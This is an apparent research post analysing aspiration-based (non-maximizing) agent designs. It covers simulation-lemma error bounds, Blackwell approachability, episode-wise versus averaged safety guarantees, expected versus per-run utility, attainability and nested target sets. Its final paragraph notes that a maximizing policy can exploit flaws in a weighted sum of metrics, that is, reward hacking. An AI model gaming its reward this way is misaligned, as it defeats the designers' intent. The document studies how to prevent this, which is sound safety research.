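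The true expected total differs from V̂^π(s₀) by the expected sum of these errors over an episode in the real environment. (If the policy has memory, V̂^π also depends on what the agent remembers.) *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the discounted-reward version by applying the value recursion one step at a time.

In the market example, an agent with an aspiration of exactly 4 apples and EUR 4.50 took transport with probability 1/3. In the model, transport had a 2/3 chance of arriving in time. The agent expects to add (4, 4) to its total if it arrives in time and nothing more otherwise. If the true chance is 1/2, the one-step error is (1/2 − 2/3)·(4, 4), or about (−0.67, −0.67). Since the agent takes transport only a third of the time, its true expected total is about (3.78, 4.28) instead of (4, 4.50).

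A general bound follows from the same formula. Suppose that a metric changes by between 0 and R at each step, that an episode has at most T steps, and that the model misjudges the probability of any group of next states by at most δ. With n steps left, the remaining total lies between 0 and nR, so the one-step error is at most δnR. Adding these errors for n from 1 to T gives

|V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀)| ≤ δR·T(T+1)/2

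for that metric. This is a finite-horizon form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, and that errors in the rewards matter less. If the model misjudges each change in a metric by at most η, this adds at most ηT.

For small errors, the bound is close to the worst case. Suppose the model predicts a yield of one unit at every step, but the process actually has a 1 percent chance at each step of stopping for good without yielding that step's unit. Over ten steps, the bound on the expected loss is 0.55 and the actual expected loss is 0.53. Over 100 steps, the bound is 50.5 and the actual expected loss is 37.2. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound, which it also proves for undiscounted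 episodes, and shows that the usual bound is the best linear approximation to it when errors are close to zero.

A designer who can estimate δ could leave a margin at each end of the target interval. With ten steps, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the planner would aim for [4.55, 5.45] to end up in [4, 6]. With 100 steps, the margin would be 50.5, more than half the range of possible totals, so leaving a margin only works when episodes are short or the model is very accurate.

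A model learned from data may be accurate only for the situations and actions the data covers. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case, in which the error also depends on how far the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. This matters for the planner, whose free candidate can be any action. One safety criterion Dima and colleagues propose is to prefer actions close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by observing people. If the model came from the same observations, this criterion should also keep the agent where the model is most reliable. They also suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could favour actions from which it expects to learn, which may conflict with staying close to the default policy.

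### One policy for a range of models

The bound still holds if the error changes from step to step or depends on earlier events, so it also limits the damage an opponent can do by shifting each step's probabilities by at most δ. For a powerful opponent, δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless, so the planner needs a different guarantee.

Robust MDPs offer one. The designer specifies a range of possible transition probabilities instead of a single value, and the agent looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable choice. For an aspiration, this means that

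V^π(s₀) ∈ 𝓔₀ for every model in the range.

In Blackwell's terms, the aspiration set must be satisfiable, with the opponent choosing the model. Each policy now has one expected total for each model, and all of these totals must lie in 𝓔₀.

An exact aspiration may then become impossible. In the market example, suppose transport arrives in time with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Apples cost EUR 1 each, so the extra EUR 0.50 in the aspiration (4, 4.50) has to come from fares. Each fare is EUR 1.50, so the agent must take transport exactly a third of the time. Each trip that arrives in time brings home at least three apples, so the expected number of apples depends on the unknown probability. No policy meets the aspiration for the whole range of probabilities, so the designer would have to widen the aspiration.

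Miryoosefi and Jin formulate approachability for episodes in which each side commits to a policy at the start. The player can use a different policy in each episode, as long as the average of the expected totals approaches the target, so approachability does not require a single policy that works against every opponent.

Suppose an agent picks apples for one or two hours each day and should bring home between 1.9 and 2.1 kg. Before each hour, the opponent decides whether the trees yield 1 kg or 2 kg. The agent sees the first hour's yield before deciding whether to stay for a second.

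No single policy keeps the expected total in this range. Let p be the probability that the agent stays after a first hour that yielded 1 kg. If the second hour also yields 1 kg, the expected total is 1 + p, so p must be at least 0.9. If it yields 2 kg, the expected total is 1 + 2p, so p can be at most 0.55.

The half-space condition holds. A one-hour day yields at most 2 kg and a two-hour day yields at least 2 kg, so the agent can always push its average over many days in the direction it needs.

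| Setting | Condition on the target set | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, no opponent | It meets the feasibility set | One policy, fixed in advance |
| Range of models, one episode | It contains one policy's expected totals under every model | One policy, fixed in advance |
| Opponent, many episodes | In every direction u, the agent can guarantee an expected u·τ of at least the minimum of u·e over the set | A new policy for each episode, based on past totals |

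If the target is a single half-space, such as a spending limit, the last two conditions are equivalent by the minimax theorem, provided the opponent has the same options in both cases and may randomize among them.

### Feedback from received payoffs

The agent has to know what payoffs it has received to push their average in the right direction. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) defines the player's strategy as a function of only the past payoff vectors. The planner's tracing map instead takes the current aspiration, the reference values from the model and the next state, none of which includes the payoff the agent actually received.

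Suppose the planner picks apples with a model in which every hour yields 1 kg. It wants a total of 1.9 to 2.1 kg, but only 1.9 to 2 kg is feasible in the model, so it plans to stay for the second hour with probability at least 0.9. The first hour actually yields 2 kg. Because the model has only one possible next state, the tracing map subtracts the predicted payoff of 1 kg from the aspiration, and the planner still aims for another 0.9 to 1 kg. If the second hour also yields 2 kg, the expected total is between 3.8 and 4 kg. An agent that subtracted the actual payoff would stop after the first hour with exactly 2 kg.

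Even with a correct model, the tracing map does not compensate for luck. Suppose an action adds 0 or 2 with equal probability, after which the agent can add any amount from 0 to 2, and its aspiration is an expected total of 2. The tracing map gives the agent an aspiration of 1 for the second step in either case, so the episode ends with a total of 1 or 3. The expected total is still 2, so the aspiration is satisfied. An agent that instead subtracted the amount already received from its original aspiration would add 2 after receiving 0, add nothing after receiving 2, and always finish with 2.

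The general scheme that Dima and colleagues start from would allow this, since it only requires that the aspirations for the next states, plus the payoffs on the way there, average to something inside the action's aspiration. If e is the current point aspiration, the rule "aim for e minus the payoff" meets this requirement whenever the result is feasible in every possible next state. In many cases it is not feasible. For example, an agent that has missed the market cannot buy the missing apples, whatever its aspiration. The tracing map, by contrast, always gives a feasible point, and the agent does not have to measure the metrics while it acts.

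Observing payoffs within the episode is also of limited help against an opponent. If the first hour yields 1 kg, the agent has to stay in case the second yields the same. If the second yields 2 kg instead, the agent ends the day with 3 kg and can only make up for the excess the next day.

### Episodes as rounds

If the agent treats each episode as one round of a repeated game, it can use later episodes to correct its average total. Blackwell's strategy chooses the policy for each episode based on the average of the totals from past episodes. While that average is inside the target set, any policy is allowed, so the agent can use the aspiration planner without restricting its choice of actions any further.

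In the orchard, this means picking for one hour when the average is above 2.1 kg and for two when it is below 1.9 kg. Suppose the trees always yield 2 kg an hour and the agent picks for two hours on the first day. One-hour days then lower the average to 2 + 2/K after K days, and it reaches 2.1 kg on day 20. For any sequence of yields, the average after K days is at most 2.1/√K from the target. The planner with the wrong model would bring home at least 3.8 kg a day on average for as long as it ran.

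Resetting after each episode also provides the recurrence that the planner's environment lacks. The agent never revisits a state within an episode, but every episode begins in s₀, so s₀ can serve as the reference state. Irreversible actions have no effect after the episode ends. Yu and colleagues rely on this structure to steer the average total.

However, the guarantee now covers only the average over many episodes, not the expected total of each one. On a one-hour day in the orchard, the expected total may be as low as 1 kg, well outside the target. A surplus and a later shortage cancel out in the average. This may be fine for a food budget but not for a medicine, where a double dose one day and none the next still gives the right average.

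The reset also has to return the environment to the same state each day, but it does not if picking for two hours damages the trees. The model then has to include the condition of the trees, and the agent faces one long episode in which the damage may be permanent. If a planner affects its surroundings in ways its model leaves out, it could violate this assumption without any sign in the states it observes.

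Steering also needs many episodes with comparable goals. In an earlier post from the SatisfIA project, *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the agent receives a potentially long sequence of tasks, one at a time. Each task is to make the expected value of some variable equal a given number, so the agent could record how far each result was from its target and steer the average deviation to zero. This makes sense for similar errands, but if the tasks differ, a surplus of apples on one errand would offset a shortage of petrol on another.

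A long record also makes the agent slow to react. Suppose it has averaged 2 kg a day over 1,000 two-hour days and the yield then doubles. The agent would bring home 4 kg a day for 53 days before the average exceeded 2.1 kg and it began to cut back. Mannor and Shimkin suggest extending their methods to averages that give recent payoffs more weight, but leave this to future work.

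## Long-run averages, expectations and single runs

An agent that steers its average total can miss the target in every run, and so can a planner that controls only the expected total. Suppose an agent has two options in each run, with totals of (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the target is a disc of radius 0.1 around (5, 5).

If the agent tosses a fair coin, its expected total is (5, 5), which meets the aspiration from the first run. But every run ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), each √50 (about 7.07) away from (5, 5). No policy can get closer in a single run, because these are the only two possible outcomes.

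Over many runs the average can do much better. If the agent has taken the first option a times and the second b times in N runs, the average is 7.07·|a − b|/N away from (5, 5). With coin tosses, a − b has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √N, so the root-mean-square distance is 7.07/√N. An agent that alternates keeps |a − b| at 0 or 1, so its distance is at most 7.07/N. Its average stays in the disc from the 70th run on, while the coin-tossing agent needs 5,000 runs to bring the root-mean-square distance down to 0.1. (Alternating requires that the agent can switch, which an irreversible first choice would rule out.)

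However, alternating does not meet the condition on expectations, because the expected total is (10, 0) in one run and (0, 10) in the next. An agent can combine the two rules by tossing a coin to choose the first option in each pair of runs and then taking the other option in the second run. Before the pair begins, each run has an expected total of (5, 5), and after every pair the average is exactly (5, 5). But once the first run is over, the result of the second is certain and is 7.07 away from the target. So whether a run meets an aspiration in expectation can depend on when one takes the expectation.

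### What averaging permits over time

If the average converges to (5, 5), the difference between the two options' counts becomes small relative to the number of runs, but it can still grow. Suppose the agent takes the first option once, then the second twice, then the first three times, and so on. After the thousandth streak, which is 1,000 runs long, the agent has completed 500,500 runs and the counts differ by 500, so the average is only 0.007 from (5, 5). The average converges even though the streaks keep getting longer. Bauso, Lehrer and colleagues (2012), in *Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs*, point out that an average can converge even if no running average over a fixed period does. Here, the average of the last hundred runs keeps returning to (10, 0) and (0, 10).

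In constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent has to respect limits while it learns, some researchers regard this kind of compensation as a safety problem. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) write in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that earlier guarantees for a common family of algorithms let an agent make up for a violation in one episode by staying well within the limit in another, which they do not consider safe in practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the example of a drone that should not leave its track in any episode, because an overly cautious second flight does not undo a crash in the first. The paper therefore adds up the violations without subtracting the margins from episodes that stayed within the limit. If this sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, violations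 are small in most episodes.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the weaker condition "cancel safety" and aims for episode-wise safety, with no violation in any episode. But both papers compare the limit with the expected total of the agent's policy in each episode, not with the actual total. Suppose the first metric must not exceed 6. The alternating agent exceeds this limit by 4 in every other run and stays 6 below it in the rest, so it is safe only if violations may cancel. The coin-tossing agent has an expected total of 5 in every run, so it counts as safe in each episode, although half of its runs yield 10. The aspiration planner gives this episode-wise kind of guarantee, which rules out compensation between episodes but allows it between the possible outcomes of one episode.

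### A thermostat that is never in range

Mannor and Shimkin's thermostat example shows the same gap within a single long run. In a version with invented figures, the target for the average temperature is 19–21 °C. Depending on the weather, the room is at 12–16 °C with the cooler on and 24–28 °C with the heater on. Choosing between them based on the running average brings the long-run average into the target range, but the temperature itself is always outside it.

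Mannor and Shimkin suggest an extra metric for designers who also care about momentary values. If the temperature must always stay within some other range, such as 10 to 30 °C, the extra metric is 1 whenever the temperature is outside this range and 0 otherwise. The target set then requires the metric's long-run average to go to 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a general criterion of this type, which evaluates the payoff vector at each step and adds up the results. The paper recommends it for penalizing dangerous combinations of values at a single moment, which an average may hide.

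Adding a metric for the momentary condition does not make that condition achievable. For a range of 10 to 30 °C the metric is always 0, but for 19 to 21 °C it is always 1, so no policy could meet the new target. Even when the target is approachable, the guarantee covers only the share of violations. If violations occur at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there are 1,000 in the first million steps, a share of 0.1 percent. This share keeps falling even though the violations never stop.

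The guarantee is weaker if the designer allows a positive share of harmful episodes. With a limit of 1 percent, 100 harmful episodes in a row can follow 9,900 clean ones. Blackwell's strategy does not prevent this, because the player may do anything while the average is inside the target set.

An aspiration for the expected total is stricter in this respect. If the metric is 1 for a harmful episode and 0 otherwise, and its expected value must be at most 0.01, then each episode has at most a 1 percent chance of harm, however many harmless episodes came before. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful episode in a hundred can still be 63 percent.

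Only a limit of zero on expected harm rules out harm in every run, because a metric that is never negative has an expected value of zero only if it is positive with probability zero. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety* uses such a metric to show that safety at every step is a special case of its condition on episodes.

### Evaluating the expected total or each total

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several metrics at once, has names for the two ways of evaluating a policy. Let u be a utility function that turns a vector of totals into a single number. The two criteria are

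scalarized expected returns (SER): u(E[τ]),

expected scalarized returns (ESR): E[u(τ)].

Under SER, one averages the totals and then applies u. Under ESR, one applies u to the total of each run and then averages.

In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) recommends SER for a commuter who wants a low average travel time over months of trips, and ESR for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Repetition alone doesn't justify SER, though. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé observe that a commute can be acceptable on average but miserable on many days.

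The two criteria agree if u is linear, but otherwise they can rank policies in opposite orders. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier et al., 2026) gives an example close to the one above, with possible totals of (11, 0), (0, 11) and (5, 5). The utility is the product of the two entries, which rewards balance. A coin toss between the first two totals has an expected total of (5.5, 5.5), so its SER is 30.25, compared with 25 for always choosing (5, 5). Its ESR is 0 because one entry is zero in every run, while the ESR of (5, 5) is 25.

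To apply the distinction to a target set, let u be 1 inside the set and 0 outside. SER is then 1 if the expected total is in the set and 0 otherwise, while ESR is the probability that the actual total is in the set. For the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), SER is 1 and ESR is 0.

If the total lies in a convex set in every run, the expected total lies there too. A high probability of landing in the set does not guarantee this. For example, a policy that yields (5, 5) in 99 percent of runs and (1000, 5) in the rest has an expected total of (14.95, 5), which can lie outside a convex set that contains (5, 5). A designer who wants both a high probability and an expected total in the set therefore has to require each separately.

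ESR can also fail to distinguish policies with different expected totals. Suppose each run gives all ten units to one of two people. One policy tosses a fair coin to choose the person, which gives both an equal chance, and the other always chooses the first person. Their expected totals are (5, 5) and (10, 0), but if u assigns the same value to (10, 0) and (0, 10), both policies score the same under ESR. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that should vary their behaviour.

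### What a guarantee for each run costs

An agent that has to get each run right needs to know what it has collected so far. In Roijers and colleagues' example, an agent catches fish at a river, then gathers wood to grill them, with two pieces of wood for each fish. With five steps left, an agent with two fish should leave for the woods, while one with none should keep fishing. Both are in the same place at the same time, so a policy that ignores past totals cannot be right for both. In Roijers and colleagues' experiments, taking past totals into account led to much better results on this task but made little difference to the final result on a random environment with 100 states.

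For expected totals, by contrast, a memoryless policy always suffices. Meeting the requirement in each run is harder still for a group of agents, since each has to know the group's total. Chouaki and colleagues study such groups. Power plants, for example, should supply every district adequately each day, not just on average. The agents in their study exchange messages to estimate this total, and do almost as well as agents that know it.

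The aspiration planner could provide a guarantee for single runs if the designer included the running total in the state and added a metric that is 1 if the final total is outside the target set and 0 otherwise. An aspiration that limits this metric's expected value to 0.05 would keep the total in the set with a probability of at least 95 percent. The algorithm would not have to change, but the number of states could become enormous. The planner can also use low variance of the total as a safety criterion, which makes large misses rarer but does not limit the probability of a miss.

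*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm that approximately maximizes ESR. It rounds the running total to a grid and plans for every combination of state, remaining time and rounded total. With T steps, d metrics and a grid spacing of α, its running time is proportional to (T/α)^d. For 20 steps and a spacing of 0.1, this factor is 40,000 with two metrics and 1.6 billion with four.

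Their accuracy guarantee also requires a utility that changes little when the total changes little. The negative distance to a set qualifies, but membership of the set does not, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary. If the expected distance is 0.05, for example, the total misses the set by 0.5 or more in at most 10 percent of runs.

Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi that should serve several groups of passengers evenly, and it beat the other methods on most measures. In one exception, a method that switched between separate policies for two groups averaged 4.1 trips for the worse-served group, compared with 3.0 for the algorithm. The tests used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

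Such tasks can be hard even without chance or an opponent. Suppose an agent passes 40 parcels that weigh 1,000 kg in total and may load or leave each one. To load 500 kg in expectation, it can toss a coin between loading everything and loading nothing. To load exactly 500 kg in every run, it has to find parcels whose weights add up to 500 kg, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. If all weights are in whole kilograms, the agent can keep a table of the sums it can still reach, with about 500 entries, but if they are in whole milligrams, the table could need 500 million entries.

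McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the same dependence on precision for agents that must never exceed a budget during a run. Their algorithms are efficient if the costs have few digits. In general, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, but an agent that may exceed the budget slightly can plan efficiently in many cases.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most of the commonly used constraints, including limits on expected cost. Expected totals are therefore easy to control largely because the policy can randomize, which does not help in a single run of the parcel task. The paper gives efficient approximations for limits on expected cost and for limits that must hold with certainty, either at the end of a run or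 throughout it. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives an efficient approximation for limits on the probability of a violation, such as a collision, but it needs an extra assumption about the transitions.

### Attainability

In some tasks the running total itself has to stay near a target. The stock in a warehouse, for example, is the sum of all changes so far, and it can grow without limit while the average change goes to zero. The two-option example shows how much the total and the average can differ. The target for the running total after N runs is N·(5, 5), the total of an agent that got (5, 5) every time. For N = 500,500, the distances are as follows.

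| Rule | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (root mean square) | 0.010 | about 5,000 |
| Growing streaks | 0.007 | 3,536 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 (7.07 after odd numbers of runs) |

Bauso and colleagues call a set attainable if there is a time T such that, for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that keeps the cumulative payoff within ε of the set at all times after T, whatever the opponent does. Their players act in continuous time and revise their actions at moments fixed in advance.

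To stay near a bounded target, the cumulative payoff has to stop growing, so the average payoff must go to zero. This is why Bauso and colleagues' condition for a closed, bounded convex set Y has two parts:

- the zero vector is approachable
- for some δ > 0, the scaled set δY is approachable.

The second part lets the player reach Y, because an average in δY over a period of length 1/δ gives a total in Y, and the first part lets the player stay in Y.

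In the main example from Bauso and colleagues, a distributor can order or return up to 5 units per unit of time at each of two warehouses. Customers order up to 2 units from each or return up to 3. Whatever the customers do, the distributor can raise each stock by at least 3 units per unit of time or lower it by at least 2. It can therefore push the stocks in any direction. The researchers prove that every target point is attainable in such a case.

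Cumulative payoffs are harder to control because old errors do not shrink over time. In another of their examples, the player chooses up or down and wants a cumulative payoff of 0. Up gives 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, while down gives 0 against left and −1 against right. If the player starts with up and the opponent always plays left, the first payoff is 1 and no later payoff is negative. The cumulative payoff then never falls below 1, although the average can still go to 0, so with separate rounds 0 is approachable but not attainable. In continuous time, 0 is attainable because the player can make the first mistake as short as it likes.

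Even when the player can correct every error, the steps may be too large for the total to settle. Suppose the player adds 2 or −2 in each round and the opponent adds 1 or −1. Every round changes the total by at least 1, so it cannot converge to 0. The player can still keep it between −2 and 3 by adding −2 when the total is positive and 2 otherwise. Bauso and colleagues leave open which sets are attainable in separate rounds.

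However, a set can be attainable without being approachable, so attainability is not simply a stronger form of approachability. In the waiting-and-going game, the player can approach neither the two-piece target nor a slightly larger version of it, but Bauso and colleagues show that the larger version is attainable. The player goes for half a unit of time, which brings the first entry of the total to 1/2. If the second entry is at most 1/4, the total is in the larger target and the player waits from then on. Otherwise the player goes for another half unit and then waits. Waiting leaves the total unchanged, whereas it would pull an average back towards zero.

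An episode's total is also a cumulative payoff, so requiring the actual total to lie in the aspiration set is closer to attainability than to approachability. The planner does not have to keep the total there after the episode ends, but it has only a limited number of steps to correct errors, and it may have none left after the last outcome.

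## Infeasible targets and the maximization that remains

An agent may also miss its target because no policy can reach it. The aspiration planner works only if some feasible total lies in the aspiration set, while ApproPO finds the mixture of policies nearest to the target. A designer who wants more control over the result can instead specify a series of targets in advance, from strict to lenient.

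### Nested target sets

Mannor and Shimkin let the designer specify a family of convex sets T_α that grow as the number α increases. The agent should approach the smallest set it can. Suppose that in the market example the agent should get as many apples as it can while spending at most EUR 3 in expectation. T_α then contains all totals with at least −α apples and a cost of at most EUR 3, so α = −4 means at least four apples and α = −3 means at least three.

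Let v(u) be the highest score that the agent can guarantee in direction u. T_α is reachable if and only if v(u) is at least the minimum of u·m over T_α for every u. Each direction rules out every T_α with α below some limit, and the largest of these limits gives the smallest reachable set. In direction (1, −1), the score is the number of apples minus the euros spent. No policy scores above 0, because three apples cost EUR 3 and any fare adds to the bill. With a bill of at most EUR 3, the agent can expect at most three apples. It gets them by walking and buying one pack, so the smallest reachable set has α = −3. Direction (1, 0), which leaves out the cost, would have limited the agent only to six apples.

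This turns a target-set method into a method for maximizing a reward under constraints. Let u_r be the weight of the reward in direction u, u_c the weights of the limited quantities, and c the vector of limits. The best reward is

r_max = min (v(u) − u_c·c)/u_r, over all directions with u_r > 0 and no positive entry in u_c.

In the example, the direction (1, −1) gives (0 + 3)/1 = 3. If there are no limits, the family consists of the half-lines from a upwards, and approaching the smallest one is ordinary maximization.

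An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate v(u) while it acts. Mannor and Shimkin adapt their multiple-directions algorithm, which trains one learner for each direction on a grid. The agent aims for the smallest set that its current estimates don't rule out. It also tries a random direction whenever its average is inside that set, and occasionally when it is outside, because otherwise it can't tell which sets are unreachable. If the sets are balls around a fixed point, the agent doesn't need this exploration because it always steers towards the centre.

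The algorithm was tested on a queue that holds up to nine messages. A message arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, and the operator serves the queue at a rate of 0.5 or 0.8. The reward is half the number of free places, and the average service rate must stay below a limit. With ten directions, the estimates of the best reward settled at the following values. The last column converts them into queue lengths.

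| Limit on average service rate | Estimated best reward | Average queue length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.65 | 3.92 | 1.16 |
| 0.55 | 3.45 | 2.10 |

The rewards rise as the limit loosens, as they should, but the estimates look too low. With the published transition probabilities, an operator who uses the slow rate only when the queue is empty has an average service rate of 0.636 and earns 4.20, which is more than the estimates for both looser limits. Either the learners had not found the best policies or the simulation differed from its description.

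The average typically moved to the corner of the estimated target set and stayed there, apart from fluctuations due to exploration. At that corner the agent uses the whole service limit and earns the highest reward it estimates is achievable.

### Targets chosen in hindsight

The smallest reachable set depends on the worst the opponent could do. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, ask whether a player can instead be judged by what the opponent actually did. In an unknown game, the opponent assigns a payoff vector to each of the player's actions in every round, and the player knows no rule that generates these vectors. The player wants to approach the smallest possible expansion of a target set that may be out of reach.

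No-regret learning suggests comparing the player with the fixed mixed action that would have come closest to the target, computed after the game from each action's average payoff vector. A player with a single score to maximize can do as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, but meeting this standard is impossible in general when the goal is to reach a target set.

In one of their examples, the player has two actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the target is 0. For n rounds, the first action pays −1 and the second pays 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin would average 0, so the player has to end this phase with an average near 0. For the next n rounds, both actions pay 1, and the player's overall average rises to about 1/2 whatever it does. Yet always choosing the first action would have averaged 0 over the 2n rounds, meeting the target exactly. The opponent can repeat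 this pattern over and over, and the player keeps falling behind.

A common remedy is to smooth the standard. Wherever the overall average is a mixture of other averages, the player is allowed at least the same mixture of their hindsight distances. Mannor and colleagues show that a player can always achieve this relaxed standard, but that it is too lenient. Suppose both actions give a payoff of 1 for n rounds and −1 for the next n. The relaxed standard then allows a distance of 1, because each half had a hindsight distance of 1. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round finishes at exactly 0, and in this game that strategy never does worse than the relaxed standard.

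Their own standard starts from a response function Ψ, a rule that assigns a mixed action to every possible set of average payoffs. Write Ψ(m)·m for the payoff that this reply earns when the average payoffs of the actions are m. The player is then allowed a distance of

sup d(Σ λ_i Ψ(m_i)·m_i, S), over all ways of writing m as a weighted average Σ λ_i m_i,

where d is the distance to the target S. In other words, the opponent may divide its play into stretches, the player earns what its reply to each stretch would have earned, and the guarantee covers the worst division that is consistent with the overall average. If Ψ always returns the fair coin, the division makes no difference and the allowed distance is simply the coin's own.

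The player can achieve this for any Ψ, even if the target is not convex and the player does not know the range of possible payoffs. It plays in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds. Before each block, it computes how far its total payoff deviates from what the replies would have earned in the past blocks, then runs a no-regret algorithm on the single score that reduces this deviation. The average payoff comes within the allowed distance at a rate of T^(−1/4), so each further decimal place takes 10,000 times as many rounds, while Blackwell's strategy takes 100 times as many. Mannor and colleagues argue that no method that controls the deviation block by block can improve on this rate.

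The same strategy lets a designer choose which requirements can be relaxed. Suppose the greenhouse has a strict limit on average energy cost and a climate target that may be too ambitious. As long as some mixed action respects the cost limit for every set of payoffs the opponent can choose, the player can approach the cost limit exactly and expand only the climate target. Expanding the combined target as a whole would loosen both requirements.

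### Doing better against mild opponents

Opportunistic approachability concerns targets that are reachable but undemanding. Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin introduced it in 2014 for players who can always reach some set, but could reach a smaller part of it if the opponent's behaviour were restricted. Suppose the opponent's mixed actions get ever closer, on average, to a convex set Q that the player doesn't know. In each round, the player forecasts the opponent's mixed action with a calibrated forecaster and plays a fixed reply to the forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, they also end up near Q on average. The player's average payoff then converges to the convex hull of the payoffs its replies earn against Q, up to a technical adjustment at the edges of Q.

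Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, apply this to prediction intervals. Conformal inference uses past forecasting errors to choose an interval that should contain the next outcome with a given frequency. The payoff's two entries are the interval's length and whether it missed the outcome. These criteria conflict because a longer interval misses less often.

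Suppose a forecaster has 19 past errors, and its intervals may miss at most 12 percent of outcomes. Sorted by size, the errors divide the range of possible errors into 20 gaps, and the opponent in effect chooses the gap where the next error falls. If new errors behave like old ones, each gap has probability 1/20. An interval that extends to the 18th smallest error on each side of the prediction then misses 10 percent of outcomes. One that extends only to the 17th would miss 15 percent, so the 18th gives the shortest acceptable interval.

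The miss rate stays at or below 12 percent in the long run against any opponent. What varies is the length.

- If new errors behave like old ones, the average length converges to that of the interval based on the 18th error.
- If the probabilities of the gaps differ from 1/20 by less than 1/20 in total, the interval based on the 19th error is an upper limit.
- If the outcomes are arbitrary, the guarantee allows intervals of the maximum length.

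Principato and Stoltz cite a proof that, in the last case, no method can guarantee anything meaningful about length without further assumptions. They know of no earlier method that combines the guarantee for arbitrary outcomes with the short intervals of the first case. According to an analysis they cite, which relies on a simplifying assumption, the usual adaptive algorithm produces longer intervals than necessary on well-behaved data. Their theorem holds only in the limit, and calibrated forecasting over many gaps is demanding, so they also describe a more tractable variant that uses approximately calibrated forecasts.

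Mannor and Shimkin's algorithm for nested sets has a similar advantage. If the opponent never uses some of its most damaging actions, the agent's estimates of v(u) may exceed what the agent could guarantee in the worst case, and it then aims for a smaller set. Their convergence result assumes that the opponent uses each action either for a lasting share of the time or only finitely often.

### When a target leaves only maximizers

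The nested-set agent ended up maximizing, although its designer had specified only sets. A target can also make an agent maximize without nested sets. Consider again the agent that picks apples and oranges over four steps. Its feasibility set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the coordinates x and y are the expected numbers of apples and oranges.

The aspiration x + y ≥ 4 intersects the triangle only along the edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4). If there is any chance that the agent does nothing in some step, its expected total falls below 4. Every policy that satisfies the aspiration therefore maximizes x + y, and the agent can choose only which fruit to pick.

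The aspiration x + y ≥ 3 admits 44 percent of the triangle's area. The agent may do nothing for an average of one step per episode. It can stop after three steps, do nothing with probability 1/4 at every step, or do nothing throughout a quarter of its episodes. The maximizing policies also remain admissible, and the designer has to add an upper limit, such as x + y ≤ 3.5, to exclude them.

Suppose the feasibility set 𝒱 has an interior, and let 𝓔 be any convex aspiration set that meets 𝒱 but contains none of its interior points. A hyperplane then separates the two sets, so some direction u and number b satisfy u·v ≤ b for every feasible total v and u·e ≥ b for every e in 𝓔. Any total v in both sets therefore has u·v = b, the highest feasible value in direction u, so every admissible policy is a maximizer for the weights in u. If 𝓔 contains an interior point of 𝒱, the agent can aim for that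 point, which is not the maximum in any direction.

Falling back to the nearest reachable target always leads to the first case. If the smallest reachable set in a continuously growing family contained an interior point of 𝒱, a slightly smaller set would still overlap with 𝒱 and so would also be reachable. The only exception is a family whose strictest set was reachable from the start. This is awkward for a designer who chose aspirations to avoid maximization, because an agent with an overambitious target becomes a maximizer when it tries to get as close to that target as it can.

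The remedy is to relax the target further than feasibility requires. The target [2.5, 3] × [2.5, 3] lies 0.71 from the triangle, and the nearest feasible total is (2, 2). Expanding the target by 0.71 admits only that total, so the agent can never rest. Expanding it by 1 admits totals with x + y as low as 3.59, so the agent can rest for up to 0.41 steps on average. The larger expansion also allows a larger deviation from what the designer asked for, and someone has to decide how much deviation to accept.

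### Maximizing in the steering direction

Even when the target is easily feasible, most of the methods use a maximizer at some step. Mannor and Shimkin's steering policies maximize the score in the steering direction, but the half-space condition only requires this score to reach a threshold, so any policy that reaches it is sufficient.

Suppose the fruit-picking agent repeats its episode many times, and the target for its average is x + y ≥ 3. After ten episodes the average is (1, 1). The steering direction weights both fruits equally, so any policy that picks at least three pieces per episode in expectation meets the condition. If the agent always picks four, its average reaches the target after ten more episodes. If it always picks exactly three, the average gets ever closer to the target without reaching it. Maximizing makes progress faster here, but the designer can accept slower progress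 in order to use a milder policy. With the target x + y ≥ 4, the threshold equals the maximum, so only a maximizing policy meets the condition.

The weights in the steering direction also change as the average moves, so the agent does not pursue one fixed objective forever. This offers limited protection against reward hacking, because a maximizing policy can exploit any flaw in the weighted sum of metrics while it is in use. If some actions are irreversible, a single episode may be enough to cause lasting harm.

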